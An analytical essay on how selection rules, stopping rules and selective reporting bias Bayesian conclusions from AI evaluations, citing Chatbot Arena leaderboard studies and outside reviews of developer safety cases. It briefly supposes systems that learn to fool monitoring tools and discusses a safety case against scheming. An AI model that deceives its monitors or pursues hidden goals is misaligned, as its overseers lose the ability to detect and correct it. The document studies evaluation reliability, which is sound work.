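Titelbaum holds that, apart from special cases such as memory loss, any theory of justification that allows no-lose investigations is false. One way to rule out such investigations is to hold that people who lack justification for a claim are always justified in believing that they lack it. The king could then reason that, if the jester were a ladies' man, the stories would have justified believing it. If he found that they hadn't, he would have evidence against the claim, so the investigation would no longer be no-lose.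 Other options include denying that justification carries over from beliefs to their logical consequences, and allowing people to trust basic sources such as perception without evidence that they are reliable.

Salow defines bias more broadly. An inquiry favours a claim if the claim's expected support afterwards is greater than its support now, even if some possible results would lower that support. Given some idealising assumptions, Salow proves that such inquiries are impossible if people can always tell what their evidence does and doesn't include, because the possible bodies of evidence then form a partition and the averaging property follows. If people can't always tell, the possible bodies of evidence can overlap, and conditioning on them can break the averaging property.

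In one of Salow's examples, a person can read an unmarked clock only to within a minute. They think they are equally likely to be popular or unpopular, and they ask a friend who knows the answer to set the clock to 53 minutes if they are popular. If they are unpopular, the friend flips a coin to choose between 52 and 54. If the clock shows 53, the person can't rule out any of the three settings and learns nothing. If it shows 52, they can rule out 54, which was possible only if they were unpopular, so their confidence that they are popular rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The same happens if it shows 54, because they can rule out 52. Their confidence that they are popular can therefore rise but not fall, and it rises only when they are unpopular.

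Salow concludes that this account of what the person learns must be wrong. Perhaps the evidence is their best guess about the clock, which they can always identify. By contrast, Das (2023), in *The Value of Biased Information*, argues that biased inquiries follow from two attractive views: that evidence can include facts about the outside world, and that people should update by conditioning.

In one of Das's examples, someone is 99% confident that a wall is both red and made of sandalwood. They split the remaining 1% evenly between a white sandalwood wall under red light and a red wall of ordinary wood with sandalwood perfume on it. If the wall is what it seems to be, looking and smelling establish both facts, and the person's confidence rises to 100%. If the wall is white under red light, smelling still establishes that it is sandalwood, which rules out the perfume, and their confidence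 rises to 99.5%. If the wall is perfumed, looking establishes that it is red, which rules out a white wall under red light, and their confidence again rises to 99.5%. The person knows in advance that their confidence will rise in every case. Das infers that it can be irrational to collect and use free evidence, which conflicts with a widely accepted principle.

In a version of this example, the approval threshold would fail to screen out unacceptable systems. Say an evaluator has five monitoring tools and is 80% confident that a system is acceptable. The remaining 20% is split equally among five possibilities, in each of which the system has learned to fool exactly one tool. All five displays will look clean whether or not the system is acceptable. Suppose the evaluator can rule out deception of each tool that isn't being fooled. If the system is acceptable, the evaluator's confidence rises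 to 100%. If the system fools the third tool, the evaluator rules out the other four possibilities, and confidence rises to 0.80/0.84 = 0.952. Both results meet the threshold, so the evaluator is certain to approve the system, even though there is a 20% chance that it is unacceptable.

Whichever theory of evidence is right, an evaluator can avoid this result by conditioning on what the displays show rather than on what the tools are supposed to establish. Five clean displays were certain to appear, so seeing them leaves the confidence at 80%. The drawback is that the evaluator must estimate how often each tool would show a clean display when something is wrong.

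Keeping a record of the displays also guards against the loss of information, a simpler form of bias that both Titelbaum and Salow set aside. In one of Salow's examples, a person asks a friend to tell them in a year that they are popular, knowing they will have forgotten the request by then. An evaluation team could do something similar by accident if the people who chose the tests left and their successors inherited only the scores.

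## Reading a result together with the rule that selected it

An evaluator who receives only a list of scores knows how the system did on those tests, but not why those tests are on the list. Someone decided which tests to run and which results to pass on, perhaps without writing down how. The procedure they used is the *selection rule*, and the same score can support different conclusions under different rules.

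### One pass under two selection rules

Suppose a system has no dangerous abilities, would fail only a test suite about cyberattacks, or would fail only a suite about biological weapons. The evaluator thinks these three possibilities are equally likely, then hears that the system passed the cyberattack suite.

If the tester committed to the cyber suite in advance and would also have reported a failure, the pass rules out "fails cyber only" without changing the relative odds of the remaining possibilities. The probability of no danger therefore rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

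Now suppose the tester first runs pilots of both suites, learns which ones the system passes, and reports a pass on one of those. If the system passes both, the tester picks one at random. There are four possible combinations:

| Condition of the system | Report | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No danger | Cyber pass | 1/6 |
| No danger | Bio pass | 1/6 |
| Fails bio only | Cyber pass | 1/3 |
| Fails cyber only | Bio pass | 1/3 |

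The tester reports a cyber pass with probability 1/2, and a third of that comes from systems with no danger. The probability of no danger therefore stays at 1/3. Every system on the list passes at least one suite, so the tester was certain to have a pass to report. The report is still informative about the type of danger, because it raises the probability of "fails bio only" from 1/3 to 2/3.

An evaluator who didn't know about the pilots would raise the probability to 1/2 after either a cyber pass or a bio pass. Both possible reports would therefore raise it, which violates the averaging property.

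Grünwald and Halpern call the list of three conditions the *naive space*, because it covers only how the system behaves. The table is the *sophisticated space*, which combines the system's behaviour with what the tester would report. *Ignorability in Statistical and Probabilistic Inference* (2011) represents this structure with a joint distribution over the true state and a reported set of states that must contain it. Conditioning gives the right answer in the sophisticated space, but evaluators usually work in the naive space, so they need to know when conditioning there gives the same answer.

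The example is a version of the three-prisoners puzzle. Two of three prisoners will be executed, and prisoner A asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die. Whichever name A hears, conditioning in the naive space raises A's chance of survival from 1/3 to 1/2. If the jailer chooses at random when both of the others will die, A's correct chance of survival is still 1/3. The Monty Hall puzzle, in which a game-show host opens a door he knows has no prize behind it, has the same structure.

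These answers depend on what the tester does when the system passes both suites. If the tester then reports the cyber suite with probability c, the probability of no danger after a cyber pass is c/(1 + c). An evaluator who doesn't know c can conclude only that this probability is between 0 and 1/2. *Updating with incomplete observations* (2014) derives the equivalent bounds for Monty Hall and shows that they disappear if the host could also have opened no door. Likewise, if the tester might have reported nothing, a cyber pass is compatible with any probability of no danger from 0 to 1.

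Van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Probability Updating*, look for the update that performs best under the worst possible selection rule. For forecasts scored by their logarithm, the best update satisfies a condition they call reverse CAR, which here means giving "no danger" the same probability after either report. That probability is 1/3. Grünwald and Halpern suggest the simpler option of ignoring the report. This also leaves the probability of "no danger" at 1/3, but it misses the evidence about which danger is more likely.

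### When the selection rule can be ignored

For any condition of the system that is compatible with a report, Bayes' rule gives

P(condition given report) = P(condition) × P(report given condition) / P(report).

If P(report given condition) is the same for every compatible condition, it only rescales the probabilities, and the result is the same as conditioning in the naive space. Statisticians call this requirement *coarsening at random*, or CAR, because a report "coarsens" the truth by revealing only a set that contains it. In the example with pilots, a cyber pass has probability 1/2 if there is no danger and 1 if the system fails bio only, so CAR does not hold.

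No value of c makes the naive answer right after both a cyber pass and a bio pass. Setting c to 1 makes it right after a cyber pass, but the tester would then report a bio pass only for a system that had failed the cyber suite. A reported bio pass would therefore prove that the system was dangerous, while the naive answer would still be 1/2.

CAR is guaranteed when no two possible reports are compatible with the same condition. This is true if the tester commits to one suite and reports the result either way, since a system can't both pass and fail. CAR also holds if the tester chooses between several suites independently of how the system behaves, for example by tossing a coin, and then reports the result either way. A cyber pass is then equally likely to be reported for both kinds of system that would pass the cyber suite, so it is correct to raise the probability of no danger to 1/2.

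The tester who runs pilots also tosses a coin, in effect, because picking a suite at random, discarding it if the system fails, and picking again produces exactly the probabilities in the table. But the tester has to pick again half of the time when the system is dangerous and never when it is safe.

In the journal version of their paper, Grünwald and Halpern show that a procedure of this kind can still satisfy CAR. The tester may reject some results and try again, as long as the chance of a rejection is the same for every system. They prove that this procedure can generate exactly the distributions that satisfy CAR. Suppose, for example, every system fails exactly one of three suites, and the tester reports one of its two passes at random. Each pass is then equally likely to be reported for both kinds of system that could produce it, so conditioning in the naive space is correct even though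 the tester never reports a failure.

The same question arises when data are missing. Grünwald and Halpern describe a drug trial in which some patients drop out before anyone measures their final blood pressure. Results from the remaining patients reflect the drug's overall effect only if it works equally well on those who left, and in one actual study the physicians thought it did not. An evaluator who leaves out runs in which an AI agent crashed or ran out of time makes the same assumption about those runs.

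The reports alone can't show whether CAR holds. Richard Gill, Mark van der Laan and James Robins proved in 1997 that, for a finite list of possibilities, any frequencies of reports are compatible with CAR. A regulator who collected thousands of reports from testers with pilots would see about as many cyber passes as bio passes. Those frequencies could arise under CAR only if every system were safe or none were. Anyone who thinks some systems are safe and others aren't can therefore rule out CAR here, but only after learning that the testers report only passes.

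Whether CAR holds can therefore depend on the prior. An evaluator who was certain that the system had one of the two dangers could safely ignore the pilots, because each report would then identify the danger. *Ignorability for categorical data* distinguishes a weak version of CAR from a strong version that depends only on the selection rule. Someone publishing results for readers with many different priors should aim for the strong version.

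### Reports that give probabilities

The selection rule also matters when a report gives a probability instead of a pass or a failure. Suppose now that a system might fail both suites. The evaluator gives each failure an independent probability of 20%, so the probability of failing both is 4%. An expert panel then puts the probability of a cyber failure at 10%. Applying Jeffrey's rule to the cells "fails cyber" and "passes cyber" leaves the probability of a bio failure at 20%.

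Grünwald and Halpern prove that this agrees with conditioning in the sophisticated space exactly when a generalised version of CAR holds, which requires the report to be equally likely in every case within a cell. Here, among systems that would fail the cyber suite, the panel must be as likely to report 10% for those that would fail the bio suite as for those that would pass it. The same must hold among systems that would pass the cyber suite. The report can be more likely in one cell than in the other, as it should be if the panel knows anything about cyber failures.

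A developer could break this condition without changing the panel's figure. Suppose the developer has forecasts for both suites but publishes only one. It always publishes the cyber forecast if it knows that the system fails the bio suite, and otherwise tosses a coin. If the cyber forecast itself has no connection with bio failures, a published figure of 10% is still accurate for cyber. But its publication is twice as likely when the system fails the bio suite, so the probability of a bio failure should rise to

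0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.5) = 0.33,

whereas Jeffrey's rule leaves it at 0.20.

The generalised condition can always be met when every report concerns the same partition. Grünwald and Halpern show how to construct a prior and a selection rule that make Jeffrey's rule correct for every report, whatever positive probabilities the reports have.

Now let the panel report on both suites at once. "Fails cyber" and "fails bio" overlap, so they are not cells of a partition and Jeffrey's rule no longer applies directly. The I-projection keeps the two failures independent, as in the earlier example of two AI systems, and gives these results:

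| Reported probability of cyber failure | Reported probability of bio failure | Probability of failing both |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 30% | 30% | 9% |
| 10% | 30% | 3% |
| 30% | 10% | 3% |

Suppose the panel could only have given the reports in the first two rows. The two reports must be equally likely, because otherwise the probability of a cyber failure would not average to its prior value of 20%. But then the probability of failing both averages to 5% instead of 4%, so no selection rule can make both updates correct. If 1% is right after the first report, the probability after the second must be 7%, not 9%.

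Grünwald and Halpern prove this for any two reports on a pair of overlapping events, unless both reports are *Jeffrey-like*. A report is Jeffrey-like if updating on one of its figures already produces the other. For example, if the panel always put bio failures at 20% and could report either 10% or 30% for cyber, the probability of failing both would be 2% or 6%, which averages to 4%. Such reports are rare, because after a small change to either figure, updating on one no longer produces the other.

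As with the mean severity grades, more reports can restore the agreement. If all four rows of the table are possible and equally likely, the average is 4% and every update is correct. The original conference paper treated such cases as isolated and included a proposition that, for almost any probabilities of the reports, no prior would produce agreement. The journal version omits this proposition, which seems too strong. If the four reports had probabilities of 26%, 26%, 24% and 24%, in the order of the table, the I-projection would again be correct for an evaluator whose prior probability that the system fails both suites was about 4.3%.

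Agreement is therefore possible, but nobody has found a simple counterpart to CAR that an evaluator could check. Grünwald and Halpern report that the obvious candidate condition fails, because the I-projection can be correct even when the candidate condition does not hold.

### When the updater chooses the tests

An evaluator who picks their own tests at least knows the selection rule. Let s be one possible way for the system to behave, such as a particular harm rate. The evaluator chooses a test t1, sees the result x1, and uses it to choose a second test t2, which gives x2. If the results depend only on the test and on s, then

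P(t1, x1, t2, x2 given s)
= P(t1) × P(x1 given t1, s) × P(t2 given t1, x1) × P(x2 given t2, s).

The factors for the choices are P(t1) and P(t2 given t1, x1). Neither contains s, because the evaluator chose the second test by looking at the first result, not at the system's true harm rate. Bayes' rule multiplies this expression by the prior probability of s and divides by the sum of the same products over every possible s. The two factors appear in every term, so they cancel:

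P(s given everything) is proportional to P(s) × P(x1 given t1, s) × P(x2 given t2, s).

The evaluator would have reached the same posterior by fixing both tests in advance. Statisticians call such a choice *ignorable*. The argument works for any number of tests, and it also covers stopping early, because running no more tests is one of the available choices. Minimal-information updates lack this guarantee, as the shifty update rules showed.

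Suppose a red team sees a role-play attack succeed and responds by sending twenty more. It can condition on all twenty-one results without correcting for its decision to concentrate on role-play, but it still has to use the right probabilities for those results. If role-play attacks work more often than others, treating them as typical would overstate the general success rate, even if the red team had chosen them in advance.

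The cancellation fails when the evaluator leaves out something that influenced the choice. Suppose pilot results y led to the choice of test t, but only t and its result x enter the update. The probability of what remains is a sum over the possible pilot results:

P(t, x given s) = sum over y of P(y given s) × P(t given y) × P(x given t, y, s).

The factor P(t given y) is now inside the sum, where it weights some pilot results more than others. Since the pilot results depend on s, the choice of test does too, and the factor no longer cancels. In the three-condition example, the tester reports on the cyber suite with probability 1/2 if there is no danger, 1 if the system fails bio only, and 0 if it fails cyber only. An evaluator who had the pilot results would know which condition the system was in. Without them, the correct probability of no danger after a cyber pass is 1/3, but treating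 the choice of test as ignorable gives 1/2.

Discarded runs can mislead an evaluator even more. The evaluator in the earlier example gave probability 0.75 to a 4% failure rate under attack and 0.25 to a 28% rate. Suppose a tester sends batches of 20 independent attacks, throws away any batch with a harmful response, and reports the first clean one. A clean batch has probability 0.442 at the lower rate and 0.0014 at the higher one, so an evaluator who thought the reported batch was the only one would lower the probability of the higher rate from 25% to 0.1%. But a tester who can keep sending batches indefinitely will eventually get a clean one at either rate. The report therefore gives no evidence about which rate is correct, and the probability should stay at 25%.

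In this case, the tester would only need to count the batches. If the evaluator learned that the third batch was the first clean one, the probability of the higher rate would fall to 0.3%, because at that rate the tester would have needed about 700 batches on average to get a clean one.

Private knowledge can have the same effect as hidden pilots. *The Stopping Rule Principle and Confirmational Reliability* (Fletcher, 2023) defines a stopping rule as *noninformative* only if the probability of stopping, given the data so far, does not depend on the hypothesis, and anything else that affects the decision is independent of the hypothesis. A tester who stops early because a colleague on the training team has warned them about the next set of prompts would violate these conditions, even if the record included every result.

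### Whether the reason for stopping matters

Many statisticians object to ignoring the stopping rule even when the record is complete. Suppose a new model wins 9 of 12 comparisons with an old one. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least this favourable if the two models are equally good. It is about 0.07 if the tester had planned 12 comparisons, and about 0.03 if the tester had planned to stop at the new model's third loss. Fletcher gives the same figures for a biologist counting the eye colours of fruit flies. Only the second result is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, although the data are identical. The probability of the data is proportional to r^9 × (1 − r)^3 under both plans, where r is the new model's true win rate, so a Bayesian reaches the same posterior either way.

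At a meeting recorded in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962), the statistician Peter Armitage agreed that posteriors don't depend on the stopping rule, but saw this as a weakness. If an investigator stops once the data have moved far enough from some hypothesis, he said, "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that". For example, anyone who keeps sampling until an average is two standard errors from zero will eventually succeed, even if the true value is zero. *Error statistics doesn’t blame for possible future crimes of QRPs (ii)* (2025), a post on a philosophy of statistics blog, makes the same point, noting that with a suitable prior, a Bayesian who uses this stopping rule is certain to end up with an interval that excludes the true value.

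Leonard Savage replied that someone who tries to sample until the data justify a false conclusion cannot be sure of succeeding. For example, an urn might hold either three red balls and one black or three black and one red. Someone draws balls, replacing each one, and plans to stop only when the evidence favours "mostly red" by at least 10 to 1. This requires three more red draws than black. If the urn is mostly black, the chance of never reaching that lead is 26/27.

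A general bound explains the result. However the investigator decides when to stop, the chance of finding evidence that favours a false hypothesis over the true one by at least 10 to 1 is no more than one in ten. Each sequence of draws that ends in such evidence is at least ten times as probable under the false hypothesis as under the true one. The probabilities of these sequences add up to at most 1 under the false hypothesis, so they add up to at most 1/10 under the true one.

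The bound is less reassuring when a hypothesis covers many values, because it then applies only on average over the prior. Savage acknowledged that if a quantity were very slightly below zero, a determined investigator could almost certainly persuade someone with a broad prior that it was positive. He did not see this as an objection, because a person with that prior had been very sure that the quantity was not close to zero. David Cox thought that such a prior partly prejudged the issue. An evaluator who thinks two models might be exactly equal can avoid the problem by giving exact equality its own probability, and the one-in-ten bound then applies to that hypothesis.

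George Barnard, who had originally persuaded Savage that stopping rules were irrelevant, took a middle position. Barnard thought they were irrelevant when choosing between fully specified hypotheses, but relevant when testing a single hypothesis with no alternatives in mind. If someone tested for extrasensory perception until the result was significant at one in ten thousand, Barnard would consider how long it had taken. Evaluators often test a single hypothesis in this way. They may ask whether results fit a forecast of 2.8% harm without having a list of ways the forecast could be wrong, and Bayes' rule can't be used without such a list.

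Fletcher's objection applies even when error is not certain. Suppose a new model wins either 50% or 60% of comparisons. One tester makes a single comparison, while another stops as soon as the evidence favours 60%, or after seven comparisons at most. If the true rate is 50%, the first tester has a 50% chance of ending with evidence for 60%, and the second has a 73% chance. Yet if both testers stop after a single win, a Bayesian treats their evidence as equally strong. Fletcher argues that this large difference in reliability should affect how much the result supports the hypothesis.

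The Bayesian can answer that the evidence is very weak in both cases. As with Salow's coin, a single win favours 60% by only 1.2 to 1, and a narrow lead later favours it by less. If the second tester never gets a favourable result, the failure counts against 60% by nearly 2 to 1. This seems a good answer for evaluators who see all the data and whose prior expresses what they really believe, but it doesn't help readers who see only "the evidence favours the new model". Those readers need to know how often the tester's procedure would lead to that sentence.

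The condition about the prior is also hard to meet. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald, 2020) distinguishes three things people can mean when they say Bayesian methods can handle early stopping: that the posterior does not depend on the stopping rule, that the stated odds match how often each hypothesis is true, or that the method limits false alarms in the frequentist sense.

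*Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2017) tested the second claim by simulating trials of a fertiliser. The null hypothesis was that plants would still grow to an average of 1 metre, and each trial ended when the odds reached 10 to 1 or after 25 observations. When the simulation drew the fertiliser's true effect from the prior, the stated odds were accurate. When it fixed the average height at 1.3 metres, a plausible value under that prior, the stated odds in trials that stopped early were too high on average. With a fixed sample size, the mismatch was much smaller.

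The prior in that simulation was a common default that few people would accept as a description of their beliefs. For corn that normally grows to 2 metres, it would imply a more than one in twenty chance that the fertiliser adds at least 6 metres. De Heide and Grünwald conclude that early stopping is safe for someone whose prior represents their real opinions, but can be a problem for the many Bayesians who choose priors partly for convenience.

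Some default priors depend on the stopping rule, so the reason for stopping can still affect the estimate. Adding half a failure and half a success, as in the earlier table of substitutes for zero, corresponds to the Jeffreys prior for a test with a fixed number of prompts. For a test that runs until a fixed number of failures, the Jeffreys prior adds only half a success. Three harmful responses in 20 would give an estimate of 16.7% under the first rule and 14.6% under the second.

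AI evaluators already rely on the Bayesian argument. *Knowing When to Stop*, from the UK AI Security Institute, cites it to justify ending a test once the estimate is precise enough. In nine trial settings, the method would have saved 57% to 97% of the planned runs and changed scores by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, the method also requires an interval one-fifth as wide, so that testing doesn't end before a rare success appears. But in a separate simulation of its model for pass-or-fail questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time.

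The method also requires questions in random order. If a benchmark starts with its easiest questions, a test that stops early will overestimate the system's ability. The institute's evaluation software can shuffle the questions but does not do so by default.

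## Evidence that AI test results are selected

Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks language models, has a close counterpart to the tester who pilots several suites and reports only a pass. Users type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds that one language model beats another depend only on the gap between their scores. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons.

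### Testing many models and publishing one

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some developers tested several versions of a model anonymously, saw the scores, and published only the version they preferred. Of the private versions tested in the first three months of 2025, they traced 27 to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, 10 to Google, and none to academic labs.

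Here the developer gives every version of a model the same kind of test but publishes only the highest score. A version can score highly because it is better or because it was lucky with its voters, so picking the highest score favours both better versions and luckier ones. The same would happen with a safety test. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a system, all with a true harm rate of 10% under attack, and tests each with 100 attacks. If the developer publishes only the lowest of the ten results, the published rate will be 5.7% on average.

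Singh and colleagues simulated the effect for versions with an average score of 1200, but their paper gives two different figures for its size. In the list of findings, 10 versions raise the best score by about 100 points, while in the description of the simulation, 20 versions raise it by about 50. These figures can't both be true of the same simulation, because the best of 20 should be higher than the best of 10. The gain depends on how widely the scores vary. The best of 10 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 100 points requires a standard deviation of 65. A gain of 50 points from 20 versions requires a standard deviation of only 27.

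The site's operators made this their main objection in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They call the simulated spread arbitrary and put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, equivalent to winning 51.6% of comparisons instead of 50%. They argue that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good. This is a fair reply to readers who want to know how good the released model is, but it doesn't help those comparing two developers' general abilities when one had 27 attempts and the other had one.

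Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard. In live tests, they submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. LMArena replied that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlap, which is true because each score had a margin of about 20 points either way. But a developer who publishes only the higher score takes advantage of this noise. If those margins are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score roughly 20 points too high on average. LMArena's estimate is lower largely because 3,000 votes would make each score more precise. The 38-point gap between the two different versions is about 2.2 standard errors, so some of it probably reflects a real difference.

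The operators have since changed their rules. Under the policy LMArena (2025) published that May, a score was "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes after release, but only if more than ten models had been in private testing at once. The site later dropped the ten-model condition and now marks any score from anonymous testing as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive (Arena, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, 2026).

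Fresh votes are the right correction for luck, provided the site doesn't simply pool them with the old ones. A score based on the fresh votes alone would remove a lucky gain of 11 points, but adding 2,000 fresh votes to 3,000 old ones would only reduce it to about 7. Singh and colleagues had also asked the site to publish every private score and to limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers can still test several versions, receive the results privately and withdraw a model during testing.

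Private testing also gives developers users' requests, which they can train on, and new votes can't correct for that training. Singh and colleagues found that training on Arena data raised a model's win rate on a related benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that this benchmark is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to the live site.

Fresh votes also don't help if the tested model differs from the one people can use. In April 2025 the site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Developers who show a model on the site before its public release must now confirm in writing that the released version is identical to the one shown.

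### How many hidden versions a lead can survive

Outsiders rarely know how many versions a developer tried. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) therefore ask how many hidden versions it would take for a published lead to stop being good evidence that the developer has a better model than a given rival.

They consider the worst case in which the developer has no better model, which is that every hidden version is exactly as good as the rival. Any lead is then due to luck. Some of this luck, G, is common to all the versions' leads, because they tend to get the same questions right and face the same rival. The rest is separate for each version. If k is the number of versions and ρ is the correlation between their scores, the chance that the best one leads by more than m is the average, over the possible values of G, of

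1 − Φ((m − G) / √(1 − ρ))^k.

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and scores are in units of their standard deviation. The term with the power k is the chance that every version scores below m. Extra attempts make no difference if the versions are identical, and they help the developer more when the versions' scores vary more independently. In Yang and Chen's illustrations, 27 related versions are equivalent to 5 to 19 independent attempts, which raises the lead needed for significance at the 5% level from 1.64 standard errors to between 2.3 and 2.8.

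An auditor could easily use the wrong correlation. In one family of five related models, the correlation was 0.90 across all questions pooled but only 0.46 for the score that determined the ranking. That score gave equal weight to a mathematics test with 1,319 questions and a general knowledge test with 14,042. The shorter test is noisier, so it accounted for 91% of the score's variance, and the models agreed much less on it. Using 0.90 would understate the importance of hidden selection. But when Yang and Chen treated the general knowledge test's subjects, rather than its individual questions, as the random sample, the correlation of the scores rose to 0.92. The right correlation therefore depends on what would change if someone repeated the test, such as the questions or the subjects.

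Yang and Chen also checked 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking based on fixed benchmarks. In 391 pairs, the higher model's lead was too small to be significant even if its developer had tested only one version, so ordinary measurement error alone makes the order of most neighbouring ranks unreliable. Of the three remaining leads, one would no longer be significant if there had been three or more hidden versions. Yang and Chen don't estimate how many versions anyone hid; they take the figure of 27 from Singh and colleagues, who studied a different leaderboard. Their guarantee also doesn't cover developers who use benchmark results to design their next version.

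### Choosing and repeating benchmarks

Developers can also select which tests to report. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) collected 5,371 developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. These scores cover only 10.3% of the possible pairs of configuration and benchmark, or about 15 benchmarks per configuration. A table from Artificial Analysis, a company that tracks models, covered 64.2% of its possible pairs, though it had only 14 benchmarks.

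They are concerned about multiplicity, their term for having several benchmarks that measure nearly the same thing. A simple average gives such a group too much influence. Suppose a system responds safely to 98% of prompts in four almost identical suites and to 60% in a fifth, very different suite. The average over the five suites is 90.4%, but counting the four similar suites as one gives 79%.

To correct for this, Lin and Lin give less weight to benchmarks whose written descriptions are similar to those of others. They add up each benchmark's similarity to every benchmark in the list, including itself, and use 1 divided by this total as its weight. Two identical benchmarks that resemble no others therefore count half each. When Lin and Lin listed some benchmarks several times without adding new results, models moved by an average of 1.95 places under equal weights and 0.63 places under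 the similarity-based weights.

The method can distort the weights when developers report different benchmarks. If a model had a score on only one of five near-duplicates, that group would get a fifth of its intended weight. Lin and Lin fix this by calculating the weights separately for each model, using only the benchmarks reported for it.

They also found that keeping a large collection of benchmarks works better than choosing a small one. When they expanded a set of ten to the full collection, the average correlation between predicted and actual rankings on benchmarks left out of the calculation rose from 0.804 to 0.839. Equal weights reached 0.840, so although the new weights protect against repetition, they don't improve predictions.

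The analysis uses only reported scores, so no choice of weights can correct for a bad result that a developer left out. A developer may also have skipped a benchmark because it was expensive, irrelevant or not yet available, so the empty 90% of the table doesn't measure concealment.

Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026) argue in *GardenBench* that developers can select which results to publish, leaving out bad ones, because they write their own model cards, the documents that describe a new model and its test scores. As an example of how developers' scores can differ from outsiders', they mention a general knowledge test on which Google reported 71.8% for a Gemini model and outside researchers reported 65.22%. This is weak evidence of selective reporting, because different test settings could also explain the gap. They cite other work on selective reporting but don't measure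 how common it is.

In one experiment, researchers ran 11 small test suites on leading models every day for two weeks in August 2026, and the top three models often changed places. A developer could therefore improve its apparent rank by choosing which day's results to publish. To correct for this, an evaluator would need the results from every day, or a new run on a day the developer didn't choose.

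### Who chooses the safety tests

These studies concern capability rankings, and none measures selection in safety testing. Singh and colleagues could detect private versions because those versions ran on a public website, but a developer can run a safety test and discard the result without any outsider knowing. The incentives also differ, because a developer may want its internal safety tests to be as harsh as possible, to fix problems before release, and still prefer to publish the reassuring results. The bias in published safety results could be larger or smaller than the bias on leaderboards.

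Developers commonly both run the safety tests and decide whether to release the model. Outside testers take part, but usually on the developer's terms. OpenAI said in a Future of Life Institute survey (2025) that government institutes and independent groups had tested its o3 model, and that it reports their findings "where possible and relevant". It describes outside testing as a supplement to its own evaluations. For GPT-5, OpenAI coordinated outside tests in areas such as deception and cyberattacks, though the outside teams used their own methods.

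*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines tests that a developer chose for itself. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. It said this would require both the stealth of a top human expert and situational awareness, roughly the model's understanding of its own circumstances. DeepMind used test tasks to argue that the model lacked at least one of these.

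Six reviewers spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They called the tests thoughtful and commended DeepMind for publishing them, but questioned the reason for choosing them. If severe harm doesn't require exceptional stealth, a model's failure on stealth tests can't rule it out. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024, and a programming error at the trading firm Knight Capital caused losses of more than $460 million in 2012, both without any stealth. The CrowdStrike example is stronger because the reviewers defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion, a large number of casualties or at least 100 deaths, and Knight Capital's losses were below that threshold.

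The reviewers also tried to work out how strongly the test results supported the claims. As with the easy test described earlier, a result is weak evidence for a claim if it was likely whether or not the claim was true. A stealthy model might often fail these tasks too if they are a poor substitute for real sabotage. The reviewers found that the exercise helped them examine the evidence from different angles, but said that its outputs were "not directly useful".

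The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and no access to any supporting risk analysis. They couldn't tell whether the safety case had played any part in the decision to release the model. Their review can show that the published tests leave gaps in the argument, but not whether DeepMind had run other tests with worse results.

### What outside evaluators can see

An evaluator with access to private documents can sometimes check what a company left out. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026 (METR, 2026). A later report allows a direct comparison of public and private versions. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which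 METR read. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this more likely too high than too low, but it also called a factor above two "plausible". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate but left out the uncertainty, which an evaluator would need to decide how far to update. This is one case, and it concerns the pace of research rather than a safety test.

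Evaluators with access to the models themselves can run tests that the developer didn't choose. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR said that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies' redactions had not removed anything important to its conclusions. Such a statement is useful because readers can learn something about the selection rule without seeing what was redacted.

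Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would have "employee-like access" and would publish the results of its risk assessments. The team has six members, and Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company can't veto their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require them to redact some sensitive findings. Broad access makes selection harder because evaluators may find evidence that nobody thought, or wanted, to show them, but Anthropic still decides which organisations to invite.

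OpenAI has kept more control over the scope. In September 2026 it published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, which Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, notes include time to fix problems before publication. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November and named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* show how the two sides divide the decisions in one of these projects, a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests:

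| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
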